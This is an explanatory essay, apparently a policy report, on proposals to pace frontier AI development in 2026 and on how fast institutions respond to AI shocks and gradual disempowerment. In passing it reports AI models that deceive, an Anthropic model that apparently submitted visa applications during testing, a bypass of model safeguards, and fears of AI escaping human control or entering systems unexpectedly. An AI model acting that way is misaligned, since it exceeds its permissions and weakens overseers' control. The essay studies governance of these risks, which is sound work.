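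He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Under the September plan, each frontier company would first give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown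 two days earlier. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI progress.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block a dangerous model's release, training or internal use. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later models. The delay is meant to stop AI systems from building their successors faster than people can check them.

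Anthropic has adopted part of this plan on its own. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, which the White House Accord also encouraged. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Anthropic will also try a 14-day waiting period after training each model that advances the frontier.

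The six-week training delay would probably postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, but a waiting period for every new model could delay fully automated AI research by about the length of the wait. These are the AI Futures Project's estimates of the median delay, given in Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research |
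|---|---|
| A single six-week delay to training | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities generally |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months |

A single training delay achieves so little because the company's other research continues. The estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland thinks the first estimate is slightly too low. They also assume the waiting periods apply throughout the coming acceleration, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

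### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

Amodei calls stopping AI development both "infeasible and undesirable." He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects enormous benefits in medicine and elsewhere, and believes developers can build AI safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. In June, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions.

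Amodei also thinks that a company can make its rivals safer by competing with them. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He says this almost always makes those companies more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and acknowledges that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race to superintelligence too, and that it could influence their safety practices from second place.

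Anthropic has a large financial interest in the outcome. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed confidentially, days before its June statement, to sell shares. Anthropic went public in November, less than two weeks before the second essay. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts the June call was genuine and thinks Amodei wants to continue at full speed.

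A leading AI company has commercial reasons both to speed up and to support a general slowdown. Its shareholders usually profit from faster progress, and a six-week delay hurts it when rivals are only months behind. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would help preserve its lead. These incentives don't show whether Amodei is right about the danger, but they give outsiders a reason to rely on commitments that someone other than the company can check and enforce.

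### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but objects that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that evaluators paid by the company's funders will not be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud it failed to expose.

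An agreement among competitors to slow down also looks like a cartel, which is why the companies want an exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026) call that request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The November proposals meet some of these objections. If Congress set the waiting period, companies would not have to agree on one among themselves, and government agencies or organisations they license would do the testing. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the law, and would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Until a law passes, however, Anthropic can change its voluntary commitments. Karpf's questions about who pays the evaluators, and how much, would also matter under a law.

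### Whether pacing would help China

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win the AI race by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, and that slowing development threatens both routes. Chinese models already lead among open-weight systems, and Alibaba's Qwen had three billion downloads in six months. Leavy fears that American companies could not compete if each model had to be tested and remain possible to withdraw.

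Parrack replies that the main American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, which should last for years, rather than a research lead of a few months. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. Racing also has drawbacks. Accidents, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, and a slower pace would give companies time to protect model weights that China might otherwise steal.

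This is a good answer to the fear that a modest slowdown would give China the lead, but it depends on export controls continuing to work and on China not pooling its chips in a single project while American companies divide theirs. It does less to address the objection about open-weight models. Lawmakers could address much of that objection by applying the rules only to frontier models, leaving American companies free to publish weaker ones.

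*America First* describes an option that requires less sacrifice, in which American companies release new capabilities more slowly but continue their internal research. Foreign developers would then have less to copy. The essay calls this speculation. Slower releases also would not reduce dangers inside the companies.

### What the race is for

Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that nobody has shown what winning would mean. One country could have the best model while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, such as attacking infrastructure that the other cannot defend.

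He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's warnings. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but treats the same systems as obedient weapons of the state when he writes about China. Amodei could answer that either outcome would be bad, and that he fears a Chinese lead partly because Chinese projects may be less careful to keep control of their AI. That is a reason to think China might be dangerous, but not that a lead of a few months would let it dominate anyone. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead because the leader can shape the rules for AI. Shaping the rules is a more plausible benefit of a small lead than military victory.

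Racing could also create the threat it is meant to prevent, by tempting China to act before an American lead became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise disputes the common belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins everything. If that belief is wrong, the payoff for being the only side to race is less than the 5 shown in the first table, so a smaller risk of disaster is enough to make holding back worthwhile.

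### Whether AI arms control would be a mistake

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that American courts would enforce an agreement at home while China's leaders ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which other governments knew about but did not punish, and the Soviet Union's poor record on arms control. They also argue that verification would be harder than it was for missiles, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email, and inspectors would have nothing to count. Instead, they want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China chips, software and expertise.

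The Soviet biological programme supports the warning about agreements without inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which Anthropic has mentioned as a loose model, is a more mixed example. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while each side's inspectors watched the other. The United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and left the treaty in 2019, but by then the treaty had constrained both countries for three decades.

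Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time, weights and engineers are all unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on chips and even on remote access to them. A government that can track chips well enough to keep them from China has some of the information it would need to verify a limit on large training runs. It would still need access to Chinese data centres, and smaller and smaller sites would matter as algorithms improved.

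An article for the Council on Foreign Relations agrees that Anthropic understated the barriers to controlling this technology. The Toda Peace Institute proposes using decades of arms-control experience to design verification for rivals that do not trust each other. More modestly, the Center for American Progress urged American and Chinese officials, before a meeting due in September, to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Such talks commit neither side to anything the other could exploit, and they might reveal whether China's leaders also fear losing control of AI.

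### The case for a full halt

Some researchers think pacing is far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whichever country built it. If they are right, no country would gain by winning the race. At a 95 per cent chance of disaster, racing alone would be worth only 0.25 in the earlier example, compared with 3 for mutual restraint. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues similarly argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

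Lifland argues for a halt without assuming that disaster is nearly certain. He believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so safety probably requires an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, and they would then go as slowly as they could without falling behind.

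This plan addresses the "they will do it anyway" argument by testing how China responds and including a fallback. Its weakness is how little time there would be for the test. If the United States stopped completely and Chinese developers continued at their old speed, they would close a four-month gap in four months. If half their progress had depended on learning from American models and they could no longer do so, they would need eight months. Major arms-control agreements have usually taken longer than eight months to negotiate, although the two governments could agree on a temporary freeze first.

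Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much safety work remains. If an extra year or two would be enough, as Amodei hopes, a domestic slowdown, chip controls and America's compute advantage might provide most of that time. If the work will take much longer, the United States probably won't have a long enough lead to finish it, and will have to choose between an agreement with China and accepting a much greater risk.

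## How fast institutions respond to a sudden shock and to slow change

Slowing AI development gives governments and companies more time to prepare. Whether they get enough depends on their response time, which has three parts:

response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to put the decision into effect

Governments notice a problem late if nobody measures it, or if the people who know about it keep quiet. They decide slowly when many parties have to agree. They take longest to carry out a decision when someone has to build something or train people. For example, a parliament can pass a law in a week and then wait three years for the inspectors who will enforce it.

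### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments could try to save time by acting before a technology causes trouble. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is hard. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

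The European Union had the same difficulty with AI. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 without rules for general-purpose models. Legislators were still debating the proposal when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they had to add such rules. According to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal.

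Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, cites this dilemma as a reason for Anthropic's earlier caution about regulation. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but did not know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer disclosure, which costs a developer much less than binding limits would. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing, and worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

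Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because predictions will often be wrong. This resembles the argument from option value. The advice is harder to follow when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the late stage, when a technology is hard to control, then begins on the day of release, before anyone has learned much about the effects.

### Five responses compared

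The dilemma tends to hold, but governments have sometimes changed a mature industry or reacted within weeks. The table compares five cases. The last row covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision.

| Problem | Starting point | Decision | Time to decide | Putting it into effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | First test, July 1945 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | 23 years | In force March 1970 |
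| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Scientific warning, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years | In force January 1989 |
| Terrorism | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | Patriot Act, October 26, 2001 | 45 days | Most powers immediately |
| Collapse of American banks | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | $700 billion rescue law, October 3, 2008 | 18 days | First payments to banks on October 28 |
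| Autonomous weapons | Governments agree to hold talks, November 2013 | Agreement to draft rules, November 21, 2026 | 13 years | No rules yet |

The Science Diplomat reported the last of these decisions in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding.

Governments knew about the atomic bomb as soon as it was used in 1945, so they spent almost all of the 23 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty deciding how to respond. Ireland proposed an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the United Nations General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961, but the treaty was not opened for signature until 1968. By then, five more states had acquired the bomb.

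Ozone loss took longer to notice. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing them in 1978, but nobody had yet measured a large loss of ozone. In May 1985 British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. The discovery may have hurried them, but it was not the only cause. They had already signed a framework agreement in March 1985, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, began supporting international limits in 1986.

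### What made the fast cases fast

In both fast cases, everyone learned of the problem on the same day, and a single legislature could act by majority vote. The talks on autonomous weapons include more than 120 states and work by consensus, so any one state can block a decision.

Officials also had plans ready. The Patriot Act revived several surveillance proposals that Congress had rejected in the 1990s. In April 2008, five months before Lehman failed, Treasury staff wrote the "break the glass" memo, which set out ways to rescue the banks. The Patriot Act and the 2008 bank rescue law mostly gave powers or money to existing agencies, so little had to be set up before they took effect.

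The danger also continued while legislators argued. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue, and share prices fell sharply that afternoon. The House passed a revised version four days later.

A shock does not always lead to a law. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. The fast cases in the table include only shocks that led to a law, so they make shocks look more effective than they are.

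### Whether speed cost quality

Legislators had little time to read the Patriot Act. The government later used one section to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and the public learned of this only in 2013. The next year, a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the collection in 2015. It had set several of the law's powers to expire after four years but then renewed most of them, so an expiry date was not enough to correct the mistake.

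Delay can give lawmakers time to remove the worst parts of a proposal. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill that followed the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to share any bomb-making information online, but the version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

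The bank rescue was just as hurried but turned out better. Congress had expected the Treasury to buy bad mortgage investments. Within two weeks, officials decided that buying shares in the banks would work faster, and the law was loose enough to let them. The Congressional Budget Office later put the programme's net cost at about $31 billion. But loose wording also let the government misuse the Patriot Act, so flexibility is safer when outsiders can see how officials use it. The rescue did not address the causes of the crisis, and Congress did not pass its main financial reform until July 2010.

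The Montreal Protocol began with a modest target, a 50 per cent cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals by the end of the 1990s, and allowed members to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990 they agreed to end production of those chemicals. Governments acted before they had all the evidence but kept the rule easy to change, which is close to what Collingridge recommended.

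### The American response in 2026

American officials learned about Claude Mythos Preview quickly because Anthropic announced it on April 7. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that companies with early access then warned that the model could endanger critical infrastructure.

Deciding took longer. President Trump was going to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. He signed an order on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), from the lobbying firm BGR, describes the signed order as a scaled-back version of the draft, while *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) calls the two texts nearly identical. The delay may therefore have changed very little.

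*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 30 days to improve the defence of government computers and set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Agencies had 60 days to create a classified test of hacking ability and a voluntary scheme for developers. Under the scheme, a developer could give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out using this section of the order to create mandatory licensing.

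Ten days later, on June 12, the government took a much more forceful step when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order followed a company's warning that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. It covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos 5. It ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

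The order came three days after Fable's release and lasted 18 days. It got a result, since the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic added safeguards before the department lifted the order. But people using Mythos 5 for defence also lost access to it for at least two weeks. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the danger justified it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins consider the episode an overreach and fear there will be more if officials keep improvising.

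The next steps were slower. On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and Trump told agencies to adopt the term in a separate executive order that day. Five days later, he named the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to lead a task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

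The task force first acted after a new incident. By October 13 it had told companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their AI systems. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

On December 3 the task force and the six companies set deadlines for carrying out the Accord, which the Jerusalem Post lists in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the same date, each is to announce how it will check that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

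Congress had passed none of the main AI proposals by mid-September. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Senate bills included an AI "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on them.

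*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that had appeared by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would restrict releases the most, by requiring approval for each advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Most of the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would take effect 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028, more than two years after Anthropic announced Mythos.

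The year's events changed what lawmakers would consider. When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* called Anthropic's ideas far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. Six months later, all three leading bills included that power. The change can't be attributed to Mythos alone, because several incidents with AI agents happened in between.

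### Voluntary promises and binding rules

A rule is binding if someone other than those who must follow it can enforce it. By that test, the June 2 order bound federal agencies but no AI company, and the June 12 order bound one company for 18 days. The Accord binds nobody. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the Accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves."

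The December deadlines are also worded more firmly in some places than in others. The companies "committed" to having minimum standards by January 31, but only "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review their compliance by the same date. Neither pledge includes a penalty. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive consumers, so a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might face a case, but one that openly withdrew its promise would be much harder to punish.

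In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), an advocacy group, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations argued that voluntary openness extends only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory government standards and for independent audits. Their objection is strongest where safety measures are expensive or slow a company down, because the company is then most tempted to break its promises. But voluntary measures are faster. The six companies can hire auditors within three months of signing, whereas a law requiring audits would first have to pass both houses. Companies that already have auditors may also oppose such a law less.

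Presidents rely on voluntary agreements partly because their legal powers are limited. Collin Hogue-Spears, of the software-security company Black Duck, told SecureWorld that voluntary review is the "legal ceiling" for the executive branch unless Congress acts. The June 12 order tested that limit by using export law. In three earlier opinions, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the order before the dispute had settled much about what a future administration may do.

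### Comparing response time with the lag

Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is the time between foreseeing a dangerous capability and its becoming widely available. It can be written as:

buffer = warning before the capability first appears + lag until others have it

Society is ready in time if its response time is shorter than the buffer. If nobody foresees a capability before its developer announces it, the buffer is only the lag between closed and open-weight models. For hacking, some recent estimates put this lag at six to seven months. A capability shown on April 7 would then be widely available between October 7 and November 7. That is about what happened, since Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

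| Event | Date | Days after April 7 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | June 2 | 56 | Federal agencies |
| Export-control order | June 12 | 66 | Anthropic, until June 30 |
| Deadline for the clearinghouse | July 2 | 86 | Federal agencies |
| Deadline for the hacking test and voluntary scheme | August 1 | 116 | Federal agencies |
| White House Accord | September 29 | 175 | Nobody |
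| **Expected wide availability** | **October 7 to November 7** | **183 to 214** | |
| Accord deadline for teams and auditors | December 31 | 268 | Nobody |
| Accord deadline for minimum standards | January 31, 2027 | 299 | Nobody |
| The three leading bills | Not law by December 4 | More than 241 | AI developers, if passed |

The government's defensive measures could start within the buffer, but the Accord's deadlines and any new law come after it. This comparison is a little unfair because the Accord mainly concerns companies' control of their own models. Its deadlines may still come in time for the next generation of models.

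None of these measures could have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from publishing Kimi. Even an American licensing law passed in May would probably not have delayed the release much, unless it cut off something Moonshot needed. The most useful work before November was therefore defence, above all repairing software.

Repairs take time too. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, normally gives a developer 90 days to produce a repair before it publishes the details. Users then have to install it. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations needed about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, counting from when a repair became available. About 8 per cent were still open after a year. Putting the two periods together gives:

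90 + 55 = 145 days

At that pace, organisations would have fixed a flaw reported on April 7 in half of the affected systems by August 30. They would have reached half by October 7 for a flaw reported on May 15, and by November 7 for one reported on June 15. Anthropic was only adding about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in early June, so many of the flaws they found would still have been unpatched on most affected machines when Kimi's weights appeared.

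Good suppliers can be much faster than this. Ninety days is an upper limit, and a browser that updates itself needs no action from its users. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' lead might have been enough for defenders of important software. The slower half of systems is more worrying because it includes many hospitals and small agencies. Verizon's figure covers the flaws that organisations had the most reason to fix quickly, so other flaws may take longer.

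In biology, institutions can do far less in seven months. Drug companies developed COVID-19 vaccines exceptionally fast, but the first American authorisation still came about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published. Most of the world waited longer for doses. Leicht and Phillips-Robins conclude that governments need to stockpile protective equipment, watch for new pathogens and screen orders for synthetic DNA before a dangerous model appears.

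Besides delaying wide access, governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by forecasting capabilities earlier. Toner cites trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a weapon. When OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, Toner considered the warning clear enough to start preparing. A government that began then would have had many more months to prepare than one that waited for an accident.

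### Adapting to a capability that has spread

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability without restricting it, taking as given that it exists and how widely it has spread. The paper traces harm through five steps and identifies ways to intervene at each. The table uses the paper's example of a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails.

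| Step | What happens | What could reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a capable model | Train it to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access | Release the model in stages |
| Use | The criminal writes to a manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make their contact details harder to find, and punish offenders |
| Initial harm | The criminal gets into secret files | Defence: train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open the files |
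| Impact | A hostile state buys the designs | Remedy: plant false documents among the real ones |

The first two steps modify the capability or access to it, and the last three are adaptation. A government that has lost control of who holds a model can still adapt. Adaptation also interferes less with legitimate users. Removing a model's knowledge of viruses may hinder a terrorist, but it also hinders medical students, whereas screening DNA orders affects far fewer people.

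Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures whether it worked. They call the capacity to do this "resilience". The last step often fails even when people understand the problem. Organisations may lack money or staff, and some measures require several countries to cooperate. Indirect harm is also hard to trace to AI.

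Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, but they admit that governments have neglected it. Resilience requires legislators to allocate money, agencies to work together, and thousands of schools, hospitals and companies to improve their defences. Restricting an AI company requires only a decision by the executive, and the company bears the costs. The June 12 order illustrates how tempting such a restriction is, although the executive order before it began some defensive work.

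Adaptation may fail if progress is very fast, and Toner adds that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Adaptation also offers little reassurance about AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Slow change without a triggering event

Some of the largest effects of AI may not have a clear starting date, as the launch of Mythos did. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control over their societies without a sudden takeover, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

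They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people deliberately control them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. A government that treats its people too badly risks strikes, lost revenue or soldiers who refuse orders.

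If AI can do more of this work, that need weakens. An employer who keeps human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind a faster rival. Each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it. But once a state gets most of its revenue from taxes on automated companies, it has less reason to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil income and can ignore their populations.

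The effects can also reinforce one another. Wealthy companies with few human employees can lobby for laws that favour further automation, and AI-written media can make those laws popular. People who wanted to resist would then have less money, less voting power and less influence over public opinion, all at once. Kulveit and colleagues think this could go so far that people could not reverse it.

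Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) draws a related distinction between decisive and accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance, job losses and declining trust. Each harm seems tolerable, but together they weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse. The final shock would look like the cause, although most of the damage came before it.

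Suppose people's influence over some institution falls by 3 per cent a year, and the government investigates only if it falls by more than 5 per cent in any one year. The government never acts, and after 20 years people have little more than half of their original influence:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

If the government instead compared each year with the first and acted once the total loss passed 10 per cent, it would act in the fourth year. The two cases differ only in how the government notices the problem.

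The discovery of Antarctic ozone loss shows why a baseline is useful for detecting slow change. British scientists recognised the loss because they had measured ozone at the same station since 1957. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its data-processing software had flagged them as probable errors. For AI, governments could track the share of national income that goes to workers, or the share of welfare and court decisions that officials approve without examining, but they would have to start before these shares changed very much.

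### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Political influence can outlast economic usefulness for some people, but this does not show that it would survive if almost everyone lost that usefulness together. States support many people whose work they do not need, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so voting, law and ordinary concern for others evidently influence states too. But pensioners' families and fellow voters still work and pay taxes. Norway has remained a democracy while earning a great deal from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil.

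Another objection is that machines replaced most farm work in industrial countries, yet workers moved to new jobs and many gained the vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that workers could find other jobs because machines could not do everything. The disagreement is therefore partly about how many kinds of work AI will be able to do. If some important work remains that AI cannot do, or that people want only humans to do, workers may keep some bargaining power.

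AI systems might also help their users resist. A person with a loyal and capable AI adviser could understand complicated laws, organise with others and notice a loss of influence early. This is a serious reply, provided the advisers really are loyal and ordinary people have advisers as good as those of governments and large companies. It is less convincing where competition causes the trouble, because an employer may still have to automate or go bankrupt even if an adviser explains the problem perfectly.

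Almost any social harm could count as part of what Kasirzadeh calls an accumulative risk, and societies often repair damage before it builds up. Establishing an existential risk would require showing that harms accumulate faster than institutions correct them and that the result would be permanent. Nobody has measured either with any confidence. Kasirzadeh's argument is still a good reason to monitor these harms together, since separate agencies responsible for jobs, elections and cybersecurity might each see only a tolerable problem.

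Slow change leaves time for adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues consider institutions that come to rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. Governments could restrict automation until a system has proved trustworthy, require human review, protect employees who report problems, and give an agency the power to remove harmful AI systems from important roles. Most of these measures would be easier to introduce while people still know how to do the work themselves.

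### Whether shocks are harder to govern

Sudden change is harder to govern than slow change in some ways and easier in others. A shock leaves institutions less time in total, but they may notice it and decide what to do almost immediately. A slow change may leave them decades, but most of that time passes before anyone acts.

The table of five cases seems to support this, but its fast responses came from one country and its slow ones from many, so the number of countries involved might explain the difference instead. Two other cases help to separate these explanations. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 26, 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that required them to warn one another of such accidents, so an international response can be quick after a shock. A single government can also be very slow without a shock. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer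 appeared in 1950, but England did not ban smoking in enclosed public places until 2007. These are only a few well-known examples, and the Chernobyl convention committed its members to little. A broader convention on nuclear safety took until 1994.

A shock cannot shorten the work that follows a decision. If a government has a seven-month buffer and takes two months to decide, it has five months left. That is enough time to change access rules or repair well-maintained software, but not to replace old hospital computers or train thousands of inspectors. Shocks are therefore hardest to govern when the remedy takes years, and that is when preparation matters most. Slow change is hardest to govern when its costs are spread out and the people who profit from it are well organised.

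The severity of the first shock also matters. Mythos's capabilities alarmed officials before anyone had used the model to cause a disaster. If the first clear sign of a capability is an engineered pandemic, officials will be moved to act only after people have died.

Early warnings like the Mythos one depend heavily on developers being willing to give them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins fear that if a company discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model, it may hesitate to tell a government that could respond by shutting the model down. A legal duty to report such discoveries would help, especially if companies knew beforehand what officials would do with the information.
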